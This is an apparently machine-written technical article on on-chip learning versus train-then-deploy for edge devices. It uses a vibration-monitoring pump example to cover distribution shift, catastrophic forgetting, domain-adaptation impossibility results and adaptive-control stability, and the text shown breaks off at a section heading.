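# On-chip learning versus train-then-deploy: can hardware that keeps learning adapt safely?

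## Training, deployment and learning on the device

On-chip learning means computing and storing changes to a machine-learning model on the same chip that runs the model. In the more common practice, train-then-deploy, engineers train a model on large computers and copy it onto a device, which runs it unchanged until somebody replaces it. The device's chip then only has to run the model, which takes less computation than training it. On-chip learning attracts interest because the data a device encounters in use rarely match the data the model was trained on. Updating the model on the device can adapt it to the new data, but can also make it worse when nobody is monitoring the device.

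### Weights, inference and a gradient step

A model is a series of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what output it produces for a given input. Inference means running the model on an input to get an output, without changing the weights. Training changes the weights so that the outputs come closer to the correct answers, called labels.

Most training uses gradient steps. Suppose a model has a single weight w that multiplies an input x. If w is 0.5, x is 2 and the label t is 2, the output is 1 and the squared error (wx − t)² is also 1. The gradient is the slope of the error as w varies, 2(wx − t)x, which is −4 here, so raising w slightly would lower the error. A gradient step moves the weight slightly down this slope, from w to w − η × gradient, where the learning rate η is a small number that the designer picks. With η = 0.1, the weight becomes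 0.9 and the output becomes 1.8. Training a real network repeats this for every weight over many examples.

*TinyCL* (Ressa, Marchisio and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that keeps learning and explains why learning takes more computation and memory than inference. In a plain layer with inputs I and weights W, inference computes each output as the sum of I × W. Training does the same, then multiplies the output errors by the weights to carry the error back to the previous layer. It also multiplies the errors by the inputs to get the gradient for each weight. Training therefore needs three multiplications per weight, compared with one for inference. Memory is the bigger problem. An inference chip can discard a layer's inputs once the next layer has used them, but a learning chip has to keep them until the error comes back, along with the gradients and, in this design, stored examples of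 older data.

In *What changes after deployment?*, Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026) survey about 70 works on learning in microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers inside sensors and wearables. They identify working memory as the main limit on these small devices. Because of this limit, most designs for images and sound freeze the feature extractor, the early layers that turn a raw input into a short list of numbers, and train only a small part after it.

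Some methods skip the backward pass. *Intermittent Learning* (2019), which presents a system for devices with an unsteady power supply, describes a vibration detector that stores two reference vectors, one for normal and one for abnormal vibration. For each new reading x, the detector finds the closer vector and moves each of that vector's weights w by η(x − w), a fraction η of the way towards the reading. Engineers call this a local learning rule because each weight changes using only signals available at its own connection.

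### A pump monitor, frozen and learning

A vibration monitor on a water pump can use an accelerometer to measure the shaking and a chip to convert the measurements into a spectrum, the amount of vibration at each frequency. *In-Situ Fault Detection of Submerged Pump Impellers* (2025) explains that such systems set a baseline of normal vibration and flag readings far outside it. A common model for this is the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. If engineers train it only on healthy vibration, it rebuilds healthy spectra well and unusual ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as an anomaly score. *TinyOL* (2021) describes an early system for learning on microcontrollers, whose design allows for an alarm when that score reaches a fixed value.

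Under train-then-deploy, the manufacturer records healthy pumps, trains the model, sets the alarm level, tests the finished product and puts the same weights in every unit. As a pump's bearings wear, its spectrum drifts from the baseline and the score rises until the alarm sounds. A frozen baseline is an advantage when the drift comes from a fault the alarm is meant to detect.

It becomes a nuisance when the spectrum changes for some other reason, such as a new machine next door or a loose sensor. On a real site, these causes occur together. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) compares vibration from a worn-out valve at a dairy plant with vibration from its replacement, both when new and three months later. It warns that the differences may reflect operating conditions as well as time in service.

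Sunaga, Kondo and Matsutani (2022) describe the closest published system to a learning pump monitor in *Addressing Gap between Training Data and Deployed Environment by On-Device Learning*. They built a battery-powered sensor that attaches to a machine with a magnet and runs on a cheap microcontroller with 264 KiB of working memory. In predict mode its weights stay fixed, and in train mode it learns from one reading at a time. Either an engineer switches modes with a button or a drift-detection algorithm switches them. The team trained models in a quiet office, then tested them beside a ventilation fan. The models with fixed weights failed to recognise a healthy cooling fan at 2,500 revolutions per minute as normal. The model that retrained in the noise succeeded, and it was also better at detecting damaged fans. The team did not compare it with a model retrained elsewhere on the same noisy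 recordings, so the result supports learning from local data but does not show whether the chip has to do the learning.

Pressing that button sets the current vibration as the new baseline. If the pump has a worn bearing, the monitor then treats the wear as normal. Automatic learning can do the same without a button press. Suppose the monitor keeps a single baseline w for overall vibration, moves it once a day by η(x − w), where x is the current reading, and sounds an alarm when a reading exceeds the baseline by more than 0.5 mm/s. Wear adds 0.01 mm/s a day. If the baseline is frozen, the alarm sounds on day 51. With η = 0.1, each update looks harmless because it moves the baseline by at most 0.01 mm/s. But the baseline never trails the reading by more than 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 mm/s, so the alarm stays silent while vibration climbs by 4 mm/s over 400 days.

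This is a risk of a badly chosen rule, and continuous learning does not always lead to it. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Algorithms for the Predictive Maintenance of Manufacturing Systems*, Malawade, Costa and colleagues (2021) tested a continuously learning detector on real bearing failures and simulated 3D-printer failures. It scored 64.71 on average, against 61.06 for statistical methods and 49.38 for deep learning. Its lead over the statistical methods is narrow, and we can't tell from an average how it handles the slowest wear.

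### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Here, the input X is the spectrum and the label Y is healthy or worn. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) factors the joint probability P(X, Y) as P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X|Y)P(Y), and classifies shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, if somebody installs a ventilation fan beside the pump, the fan adds a new hum to the spectrum but doesn't change whether the pump is healthy.

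Label shift changes how common each class is, but not what each class looks like. For example, if the pumps at a site age together, the share of worn bearings might rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. If the monitor catches 90% of worn bearings and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy ones, an alarm means a worn bearing about 15% of the time at the start and about 67% later, even though the model and the signs of wear have not changed.

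Concept drift is a change in the correct label for a given input. If the plant moves the pump to a sterile filling line, where engineers want the bearing replaced at a much lower level of vibration, a spectrum that used to be labelled "healthy" should now be labelled "replace". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen wherever classes depend on a frame of reference. The experiments in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) simulate concept drift by reshuffling the labels and leaving the inputs unchanged. If the inputs look the same as before, unlabelled vibration data cannot reveal the change, so someone has to give the monitor that information.

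Engineers use the term "concept drift" loosely. Sunaga and colleagues apply it to their ventilation-fan problem, while Pavan and colleagues use it for any repeated change after which old knowledge loses its value. The survey by Pavan and colleagues groups systems by when change occurs: those whose data change once, at installation; those whose data keep changing; and those that encounter new classes while the old ones still matter. It leaves out systems whose data don't change, because learning on the device then has no advantage and retraining offline with more labelled data is a more reliable way to improve them.

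### Four responses to shift

An owner whose data have shifted can do four things, with quite different demands.

| Response | Data | Connection | Time until it takes effect | Energy on the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model frozen | None | None | Nothing changes | Inference only |
| Retrain centrally and send an update | Field recordings, usually with labels | Up for data, down for new weights | Collection, training, testing and delivery | Mostly radio |
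| Adapt without changing weights | Recent readings or a few worked examples | None if the model runs locally | Almost at once | Tiny for a new alarm level, large for a long context |
| Change weights on the device | Recent readings, plus labels or a substitute | None for the update itself | One reading, or as long as it takes to fill a buffer | Training as well as inference |

The main drawback of central retraining is the amount of data the device must send by radio. The sensor built by Sunaga and colleagues sends a 20-byte result when it learns locally, but 1,024 bytes of processed spectrum per reading when a server does the retraining. At their radio's rate of about 5.47 kilobits per second, the larger message takes around 1.5 seconds, so only the version that learns locally could take a reading every second and still adapt. At one reading an hour, though, they found no significant difference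 in time or energy. Bearings that wear over months hardly need more frequent readings, so the energy argument for local learning is weak for this pump. It is stronger for robots, drones and wearables. In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2026) judge periodic retraining generally too slow and power-hungry for such devices.

Recalibration is the least resource-intensive way to adapt a model without changing its weights. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025) reports that the engineers' fixed vibration limit of 5.0 mm/s flagged no readings, while a limit of 1.64 mm/s, computed from the data, flagged 37. The computed limit was the 95th percentile of the readings, so the 37 flags are not evidence that it detects faults better, because such a limit flags about one reading in twenty whether or not anything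 is wrong with the pump.

Large language models can also adapt through in-context learning, in which the user puts worked examples into the model's input and the output follows their pattern without any change to the weights. Hajizada and colleagues point out that these models have billions of weights and must reprocess the examples at every query, which is demanding for a small device. Designers can also combine approaches. A chip from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, described in The Korea Herald's *AI soulmate?*, retrieves stored conversations to shape its replies, which requires no weight changes, and also makes small weight updates from user feedback.

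Changing weights on the device needs no connection, but it does need a source of correct answers, which Pavan and colleagues find is often the real obstacle. Successful applications got round this by asking the user for a few examples, taking labels from a second sensor, running a scripted enrolment session, or learning only what "normal" looks like. The track record is more limited than the number of papers suggests. For data that keep changing, such as those from a wearing pump, the only real-world application in the survey was sensor calibration.

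### Where, when and who

Arguments about on-chip learning often run together where an update is computed, when it takes effect, and who checks it.

Training can happen on the chip, in a data centre or somewhere in between. *Hypnos brings continual learning to RISC-V edge devices* (Daws, 2026) describes a system that learns on the chip but leaves heavier training to a smart charger instead of a cloud server. Even a chip that does all its own learning may depend on outside help. Hajizada and colleagues ran both inference and learning on Loihi 2, an Intel chip that imitates the spiking of nerve cells, but a host computer compared each prediction with the correct label and sent back the result.

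A chip that can learn need not learn continuously. Many of the systems in the survey by Pavan and colleagues collect a fixed number of examples, learn once, and then only run inference. Others update on every reading. One brain-machine interface starts learning only when its accuracy falls below an acceptable level. A chip can also compute new weights and set them aside while it keeps using the old ones to produce outputs, but this requires memory for a second copy.

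That pause allows for an update gate, a check that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect. An engineer, the manufacturer or an automatic test can do this check, but quite often nobody does. Pavan and colleagues list "validation cannot happen on-device" among the constraints of the field, which seems too strong. A spectrum of the kind Sunaga and colleagues use takes 1,024 bytes, so fifty recordings of failing bearings fit in about 50 KiB of permanent storage, and the monitor can test every proposed update on them. Such a test is much better than none, though it covers only the failures somebody recorded.

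The choices combine freely. A plant can let its monitors compute new weights every night and install none of them until an engineer signs. A manufacturer can retrain in a data centre and push the result untested to ten thousand pumps, which is riskier, although no device has learned anything. (Some regulators draw a line of their own, between a model that has finished learning and one that has not.)

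### What learning on the device does change

When learning happens on the device, the raw data can stay there, which helps privacy and saves radio time. But the manufacturer loses the recordings that might have shown the same fault spreading through a whole product line.

There is also no central copy to test first. Pavan and colleagues observe that the model that will eventually run on the device does not yet exist during evaluation, so researchers hold back some real data and replay it as a simulated stream. This tests the learning procedure on one possible sequence of data, but a pump monitor in use will learn its weights from a different sequence.

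Learning on the device also makes units of the same product diverge. Ten thousand pump monitors that start out identical may all be running different models within months, because each adapts to its own pump. When one monitor misses a failure, an engineer cannot reproduce the fault on another unit, and needs that monitor's own weights and probably a log of its updates.

All of these devices must balance plasticity, the capacity to learn new things, against stability, the retention of old ones. For example, if a new ventilation fan adds a harmless 0.8 mm/s to the single-baseline monitor's reading, a frozen baseline gives false alarms for as long as the fan runs. With η = 0.1 the false alarms stop after five days, but the monitor never reports the worn bearing. With η = 0.01 it reports the wear on day 69, but it gives false alarms about the fan for 47 days and would miss wear that developed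 at half the speed. Changing η reduces one kind of error but increases the other, because the monitor measures the effects of the fan and the bearing as the same quantity. Telling them apart requires further information, such as a label, a second sensor or a maintenance record. Networks with many weights are also prone to catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data.

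### The case against standing still

Pittorino and Roveri (2026) make the strongest recent case for adaptation in their position paper, *From Edge AI to Adaptive Edge AI*. They call static deployment "operationally incomplete" and argue that a fixed model on an edge device (one that works close to where its data arise) must fail if it runs for long enough. Over time, input data change, sensors age, batteries run down and chips overheat. They argue that a system that cannot adapt will eventually either exceed its limits on energy and delay or become unreliable, often while its outputs still carry high confidence.

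The paper reports no experiments, and part of its thesis is true almost by definition, because "edge" hardware needs to adapt if the term implies long service in changing conditions. Pittorino and Roveri concede that a frozen model may be adequate over short periods or in tightly controlled settings, such as factory inspection under steady light. They count recalibration, lower numerical precision and handing work to another computer as adaptation, as well as changes to the weights, so a reader can accept the whole argument without accepting on-chip training. Both also co-wrote the survey by Pavan and colleagues, so the survey is not independent support.

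Pittorino and Roveri's list of open problems is more useful for safety. One problem is how a device without labels can decide when to start an update and whether to keep it or roll it back. The device must rely on substitutes for labels, such as reconstruction error or agreement between several models, and these can mislead in the same conditions that made the update necessary. A system that learns from its own outputs may reinforce its mistakes while the substitute score improves. Pittorino and Roveri also ask researchers to count the resources used for monitoring and updating as well as inference, and to report results as a time series with a frozen model for comparison.

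### What "safe" means here

From here on, "safe" adaptation means that required behaviour stays within stated limits after every update. The requirements are written down first, each with a measure m and a limit c. If wₜ is the set of weights after update t, then m(wₜ) ≤ c must hold for every requirement and every t. A single breach makes the adaptation unsafe, even if average accuracy improves. A frozen model can also breach the limits if the data shift.

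The pump's owner might require the monitor to miss at most 5% of stored recordings of failing bearings, raise at most one false alarm a month, and always sound the alarm above 5.0 mm/s. The last rule needs no learning, because a fixed comparison outside the model can enforce it as long as no update can access that comparison.

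## What theory says about learning from a changing world

Learning on the device is worthwhile when the world changes quickly relative to the noise in the readings. For a single drifting number, a short calculation gives the exact point at which it becomes worthwhile.

### When learning beats freezing

Suppose a device tracks one number, such as a pump's healthy vibration level. At each step the true level moves by a random amount with mean zero and variance q (the average squared size of the move). The device takes a reading, which equals the true level plus noise of variance r, and moves its estimate a fraction a of the way towards the reading. This update is the single-baseline monitor's rule with a in place of η.

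Let P be the average squared error of the estimate once the process has settled. By the time of the next update the true level has moved again, so the squared error has grown from P to P + q. The update keeps a fraction 1 − a of that error and adds a fraction a of the new noise. Because the old error, the drift and the noise are independent, their average squares add up:

P = (1 − a)²(P + q) + a²r

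Collecting the terms in P gives

P = ((1 − a)²q + a²r) / (a(2 − a))

With r = 1 and q = 0.01, P is about 0.095 at a = 0.1. It rises to 0.50 at a = 0.01, because the estimate lags behind the true level, and to 0.34 at a = 0.5, because the estimate follows the noise. For small steps, P is approximately q/(2a) + ar/2, so the best step is near √(q/r), which is 0.1 here.

A frozen estimate that starts out exact has no error at first, but its average squared error grows by q at every step. After about ten steps it passes 0.095, the average error from on-device learning. If nothing drifts (q = 0), learning at a = 0.1 still has an error of 0.053, while a frozen estimate has none. A manufacturer who resets the estimate to the exact value every twenty steps gets an average error of 0.095, the same as learning on the device. So the case for on-chip learning depends on how far things drift between the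 updates a manufacturer could send.

Wear is worse than this model suggests because it moves in one direction. *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (2020) analyses the least-mean-squares rule, the standard gradient step for linear models. With step size a, the error from drift scales as 1/a when the drift averages zero, but as 1/a² when it has a steady direction. Halving the step size therefore doubles the error from drift that averages zero and quadruples the error from steady wear. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) proves a similar bound for a wider class of problems, with separate terms for starting error, noise and lag. Its best step size also increases with drift and decreases with noise.

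Many training methods shrink the step towards zero over time, which averages out the noise when the target stands still. *Asynchronous adaptive networks* (2015) explains that this is unsuitable for continuous adaptation. If a = 1/n at step n, the estimate is the plain average of all readings so far, and its drift error grows without limit, at about a third of the frozen estimate's rate. A device that has to keep adapting needs a constant step, so its estimate always contains some error from noise.

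All these results concern averages, whereas safe adaptation requires every single update to stay within its limits. At a = 0.1 the typical error is √0.095, or about 0.31. If the drift and noise follow a normal distribution and the owner tolerates errors of up to 1, the estimate is outside the limit about 0.12% of the time. Over a long service life a breach is almost certain. (The frozen estimate typically breaches within the first hundred steps, so this is hardly an argument for freezing.)

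### Why learning one task damages another

A device that tracks one number has only one task, so it has no others to forget. Forgetting arises when several tasks share the same weights, and a linear model with two inputs is enough to show this.

A linear model's output for an input x is w·x, the sum of each weight times the matching part of x. Suppose the output is already correct for the first task's input u, which has length 1. The second task's input v also has length 1 and lies at an angle t to u, and the output for v is too low by e. The smallest weight change that corrects this is to add ev, which raises the output for v by e because v·v = 1. It also changes the output for u by e(u·v) = e cos t, so the squared error on the first task rises from zero to e² cos² t. That error is 0.25e² at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees.

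For a given error, similar tasks interfere more, but they also leave less error to correct. Suppose training started from zero weights and some weight vector of length 1 fits both inputs. Then the error e is at most sin t, where t is the angle between the inputs, and the damage is at most sin² t cos² t. This bound peaks at 0.25 when t is 45 degrees and is zero when the inputs coincide or are at right angles.

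Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, generalise this to long sequences of tasks, each with many examples. They train a linear model on one task until its error is zero, then move to the next without access to the old data. They assume the model has more weights than any single task can determine, and that one set of weights of limited magnitude fits all the tasks perfectly. They measure forgetting as the average squared error over all tasks so far, scaled so that 1 is the worst possible.

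With two tasks, they prove that the model forgets nothing, whatever the labels, only if every angle between the tasks' input spaces is 0 or 90 degrees. With many tasks in an arbitrary order, each seen once, forgetting can come arbitrarily close to 1. In their worst-case sequence, consecutive tasks are similar, but the last is almost at right angles to most of the earlier ones. A model can therefore forget early tasks even when each task differs only slightly from the one before.

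Repeating tasks reduces forgetting. If T tasks recur in a fixed cycle, with T at least 3, worst-case forgetting after k rounds of training is at most T²/√k. A second bound falls as 1/k but grows with the number of weights. Forgetting therefore approaches zero, but the guarantee is weak in practice. For a pump that learns four seasons in turn, T²/√k drops below 0.1 only after 25,600 seasons. Forgetting on real data may be much lower than this bound. If the tasks come in random order, expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k regardless of the number of tasks, where d is the number of weights and r is the average number that a task determines.

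*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) tightens the random-order bound and adds one that does not depend on the number of weights, which matters for large networks. It also gives the first rates for random orders without repeated tasks, so random order helps even when no task returns. A device in the field can't choose the order in which conditions such as the seasons arrive, but it can store old examples and mix them into training on new data, which is called replay. *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning* (2026) finds in its theoretical analysis that more replay can make a model worse at adapting, and that replay can't reduce the error on old tasks below a certain floor.

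The assumption that one set of weights fits everything rules out concept drift, such as the pump's move to the sterile filling line. No weights can give both the old and the new answer unless the input also includes the pump's location. Without that input, the model should forget the old answer.

### The memory that perfect retention needs

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, ask what an algorithm would need to never forget. They use a yes-or-no criterion for whether weights are acceptable for a task. For any sequence of tasks from a permitted set, an optimal algorithm must end each task with weights that are acceptable for that task and all earlier ones. This has the same form as the safety condition m(wₜ) ≤ c, with old tasks as the requirements.

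A model with one weight shows what a device must remember. Suppose one task accepts values from 0.2 to 0.8, the next accepts 0.5 to 1.0, and the device settles on 0.7. A third task then accepts only 0.4 to 0.6. The value 0.55 suits all three tasks, while 0.45 fails the second, but storing only 0.7 does not give the device enough information to choose between them. It needs to have stored the range from 0.5 to 0.8. That takes two numbers for one weight, but with thousands of weights the boundary of the acceptable region can become more complicated with every task. Knoblauch and colleagues call this requirement perfect memory. The algorithm must be able to reconstruct at least one member of every group of equivalent solutions that earlier tasks have not ruled out, though it need not keep the raw data.

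The theorem assumes that future tasks can vary enough to single out any one of these groups. If the designer knows that only a few kinds of change can occur, the system may need far less memory.

Knoblauch and colleagues also prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the acceptable regions can be arbitrary polytopes (flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions). No known algorithm solves every large instance of an NP-hard problem in a manageable time. The claim looks too strong for their example, a linear model that must predict every data point to within a fixed tolerance. Each data point adds two linear inequalities, and linear programming can find weights that satisfy a stored list of these in polynomial time. The hardness must therefore come from how the algorithm represents the regions, or from models more complex than linear ones.

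For safety, checking weights matters more than finding them. The pump monitor's update gate only has to test each proposed model on its stored recordings, which is quick. The hardness result affects how often the device finds an update that passes.

In *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) later quantified the memory required. They let an algorithm draw unlimited examples from each of k tasks and required an error of at most ε on every task. They again assumed that one rule fits every task. For some families of rules, an algorithm that goes through the tasks once needs memory proportional to kdb/ε, which is no less than it would need to keep a separate model for each task. Here d measures the richness of the family and b is the number of bits in one example.

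If the algorithm can go through the whole task sequence c times, the factor k/ε shrinks to (k/ε)^(2/c), apart from slowly growing terms. With 100 tasks and an allowed error of 1%, k/ε is 10,000. Four passes reduce it to 100, and eight reduce it to 10. This only works if the final model can lie outside the original family, for instance as a vote among several simpler models. Chen and colleagues point out that robots and cars often revisit similar surroundings, so several passes are less unrealistic than they sound.

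Both papers favour replay. Knoblauch and colleagues use perfect memory to explain why replay had outperformed regularisation in published comparisons. Regularisation discourages changes to the weights that earlier tasks relied on. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular replay method will do well. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) notes that the earlier theory gave no rigorous account of how well models trained with replay perform on new data.

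### Two worlds with the same inputs

The results so far assume that the device receives correct answers. Often it receives only inputs, and then no algorithm can guarantee improvement without further assumptions.

Suppose the pump monitor has labelled recordings from the factory and unlabelled field recordings that contain a new hum. The hum could come from a harmless fan or a failing bearing, and the recordings would be identical in both cases. Any procedure that uses only these data therefore produces the same model in both. If that model calls a fraction p of the humming recordings healthy, its error on them is 1 − p if the source is the fan and p if it is the bearing. The two errors add up to 1, so in at least one case the model is wrong on at least half of these recordings. More recordings or a larger network would not help. Entropy minimisation, which adjusts a model to make its outputs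 more confident, would not help either, because it makes the same adjustment in both cases.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turn this argument into theorems. The algorithm gets labelled examples from a source (the factory) and unlabelled ones from a target (the field), and has to choose a rule that works on the target. They examine three assumptions:

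- Covariate shift: any given input has the same correct label in both places.
- Similar inputs: source and target assign nearly the same probability to every region where two candidate rules disagree.
- A good common rule: at least one candidate has a low total error over source and target.

Assuming covariate shift and similar inputs is not enough to guarantee low error, and neither is assuming covariate shift and a good common rule. In either case, for any algorithm and any number of examples, there is a labelling that satisfies both assumptions but, with probability at least one half, gives the algorithm an error of at least one half.

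Covariate shift is a weak assumption. In one published example, the source inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny number, all labelled 0, and the target inputs are the even multiples, all labelled 1. The two sets interleave so finely that simple threshold rules can hardly tell them apart. Covariate shift holds because no input has two different labels, but a rule learned from the source gets nearly everything in the target wrong.

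Similar inputs and a good common rule are enough when both are present. An earlier result that Ben-David and colleagues cite shows that any candidate rule's error differs between source and target by at most the distance between the inputs plus the best common rule's total error on source and target. But this guarantee already holds for a model trained only on factory data, so it supports freezing the model as much as adapting it. A device can check only part of the guarantee, because it can estimate the distance between inputs from unlabelled data but not the error of the best common rule.

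Adapting can even do harm where a frozen model would have worked. One popular method, re-weighting, gives more weight to the source examples that resemble the target. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where the label is 0. The candidate rules predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The threshold that best fits all the source data is 0.7. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, where this rule predicts 0 and the re-weighted rule almost always predicts 1. The algorithm receives the same data whether the true label of these inputs is 1 or 0. Re-weighting cuts the error from 100% to nearly zero if the label is 1, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% if the label is 0.

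Learned features do not solve the problem. A common approach trains a network so that source and target inputs look alike after the first few layers. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the inputs do look alike at that point and the source error is low, but the model still fails on the target.

Stronger assumptions can help, but Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong ones, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which unlabelled target data provably help and can replace most of the labelled data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that their negative result assumes the algorithm knows so much about the target that one labelled target example would be enough to find a perfect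 rule. This is quite encouraging for devices that can occasionally ask someone for a label. When some target labels are available, *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) shows how to weight source and target errors according to the sample sizes and the distance between the two distributions.

Unlabelled data can be enough under label shift. With the earlier detection rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 5%, a monitor sounds an alarm on 0.9s + 0.05(1 − s) of the readings if a fraction s of the bearings is worn. An alarm rate of 13.5% therefore means that s is 10%, which the monitor can calculate without labels. But the calculation only works if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. If only 1% of the bearings are worn, a new fan that raises the false-alarm rate to about 12.7% produces the same alarm rate.

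Adaptation without labels may still work in most cases, since engineers often know that one of the two worlds is implausible. But this knowledge comes from outside the data, and the device cannot confirm it by collecting more unlabelled readings.

### What adaptive control proves

Since the 1950s, control engineers have studied adaptive control, in which a controller's parameters change while it runs. Much of the early interest came from autopilots, including the one on the X-15 rocket plane that broke up in 1967. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces how early gradient rules could become unstable and how engineers replaced them with rules they could prove stable.

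A controller with one adjustable parameter, θ, shows how the proof works. Suppose a machine's state x changes at the rate bx + u, where u is the control signal and b is an unknown constant. The designer wants x to follow a reference m that changes at the rate −m + s, where s is the command. The controller applies u = θx + s. If the designer knew b, they would set θ to θ* = −1 − b, and the machine would behave exactly like the reference.

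Let e = x − m be the tracking error and φ = θ − θ* the parameter error. Substituting these into the equations shows that e changes at the rate −e + φx. The controller can measure e and x but not φ, and it adjusts θ at the rate −γex, where γ sets the speed of learning. Now consider

V = e² + φ²/γ

Its rate of change is 2e(−e + φx) − 2φex. The terms in φ cancel and leave −2e², which is never positive, so V can never increase. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function, and it behaves much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Suppose b = 1, so that the ideal θ is −2, and the controller starts with θ = 0, e = 0 and γ = 4. Then V starts at 2²/4 = 1, so the error can never exceed 1. One can also show that e shrinks to zero for any bounded command. The bound on the error holds at every moment of operation, which makes it much closer to the definition of safety than a bound on an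 average.

The proof of stability depends on the model being right. In what the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) calls the "ideal case", the designer knows the machine's delay, the maximum complexity of its equations and the direction in which the control acts. In 1985 Charles Rohrs and colleagues published a famous counterexample. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, numerical simulations showed that a controller of the provably stable kind could become unstable when there were disturbances or unmodelled dynamics. Unmodelled dynamics are parts of the machine's behaviour that the equations leave out, such as a motor's slight delay in responding.

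This can happen in the one-parameter controller when its task is to hold x at zero, so that m and s are both zero and e = x. The rule then changes θ at the rate −γx², so sensor noise or any other disturbance pushes θ down, and nothing pushes it back up. If the squared reading averages 0.01 and γ is 4, θ falls by 0.04 a second. This is harmless in the simple model, where a more negative θ only makes control firmer. But if the motor responds through two successive lags of a tenth of a second each, and b = 1, the loop is stable only while θ is between −16.2 and −1. Starting from −2, θ crosses −16.2 after about six minutes, and the machine begins to oscillate. The oscillation increases x², so θ falls even faster.

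This is called parameter drift. The controller may perform well by every available measure for hours while its parameter moves towards instability. Faster learning (a larger γ) tightens the bound on the error in the ideal proof, but here it brings the instability sooner.

Two of the three common remedies are dead zones and leakage. A dead zone stops the learning whenever the error is small enough to be noise. It requires a known limit on the disturbances and leaves small errors uncorrected. Leakage adds a term that constantly pulls θ towards a default, usually zero. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare this sort of correction to regularisation in machine learning. Leakage can cause instability in quiet periods. In the example, θ would fade from −2 towards zero, and once it passed −1 the machine would be unstable until a large error made the controller learn again.

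Projection keeps θ inside a range that the designer fixes in advance. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) prove that projection keeps a one-parameter controller bounded for any bounded command and for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's counterexample. The designer must know a limit on b, and the loop must be stable with θ fixed at the edge of the range. In the example, with b known to lie between −1 and 1, the limit on the size of θ must be above 2 and below 16.2. Projection is probably the most useful of the three ideas for on-chip learning, and certified regions for a network's weights apply it on a larger scale. However, the proof guarantees only that the error stays finite, and the error could still be too large for a particular owner.

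More elaborate guarantees have similar limits. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) reports that the bounds for a general solution from the 1980s worsen so fast as parameter uncertainty grows that they guarantee only negligible robustness. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantees no longer hold from every starting point when there are unmodelled dynamics and limits on the control signal.

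A controller can find the true parameters only if its inputs keep varying in enough different ways, a condition called persistent excitation. Any device in steady conditions will have difficulty meeting it. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe results in which enough excitation, relative to the size of the disturbance, keeps the system bounded without any change to the learning rule. Without enough excitation, the parameters can drift for a long time and then cause a sudden burst of large errors. A machine that has run smoothly for months may therefore be less safe than its record suggests. The remedy is to vary its inputs deliberately, though its owner may object.

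### Why the proofs do not carry over to deep networks

The Lyapunov proof works because the parameter error enters the equations linearly, as φx, so the learning rule can cancel it exactly. In a network with several layers, the output depends on products of weights from different layers. Annaswamy and Fradkov show that the cancellation then leaves a remainder that no simple rule can remove. There are solutions for outputs that curve in only one direction as the parameters change, but the hidden layers of a deep network generally do not meet that condition, and the solutions need more than gradient steps.

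A network with two weights illustrates the problem. Its output is w₁w₂x, and the correct output is x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), always gives zero, and the gradient there is also zero. There is therefore no single θ* to measure the distance from, and a straight path from one good solution to another can pass through a bad one.

A network also only approximates the machine it controls, and the error acts as unmodelled dynamics. A bigger network may not solve this. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability when the unmodelled part is small enough, but warns that a deeper or wider network can reduce both that part and the amount of it the proof allows.

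Even if the proof carried over perfectly, it would leave two problems. The controller can measure its error at every moment by comparing x with the reference, but a pump monitor that classifies bearings might receive the correct answer months later, or never. A small tracking error now also does not show how the controller would handle conditions it last encountered a year ago, which is the question the theory of forgetting addresses.

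The mathematics applies best to a network whose early layers stay fixed while only the last layer learns. If that layer computes a weighted sum of the features, its output is linear in the weights that change, so the formulas for tracking and forgetting hold with features in place of raw inputs. Evron and colleagues note that their results also apply to very wide networks whose features barely change during training. But the fixed features must contain the information needed for the new task. If a new fault and a harmless hum produce the same features, the last layer can't distinguish them, whatever its weights.

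## Measurements on chips that learn only a final layer

The best-measured learning chips freeze the feature extractor and learn only a small layer on top of it. *Versatile On-device Adaptation at the Edge* (den Blanken, Lefebvre and Frenkel, 2026) points out that most earlier learning chips did the same. The learning layer receives only a few features (64 for a one-second recording in one keyword chip). It can often learn without gradient steps, which avoids the memory those steps need.

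### How CLP-SNN finds the nearest prototype

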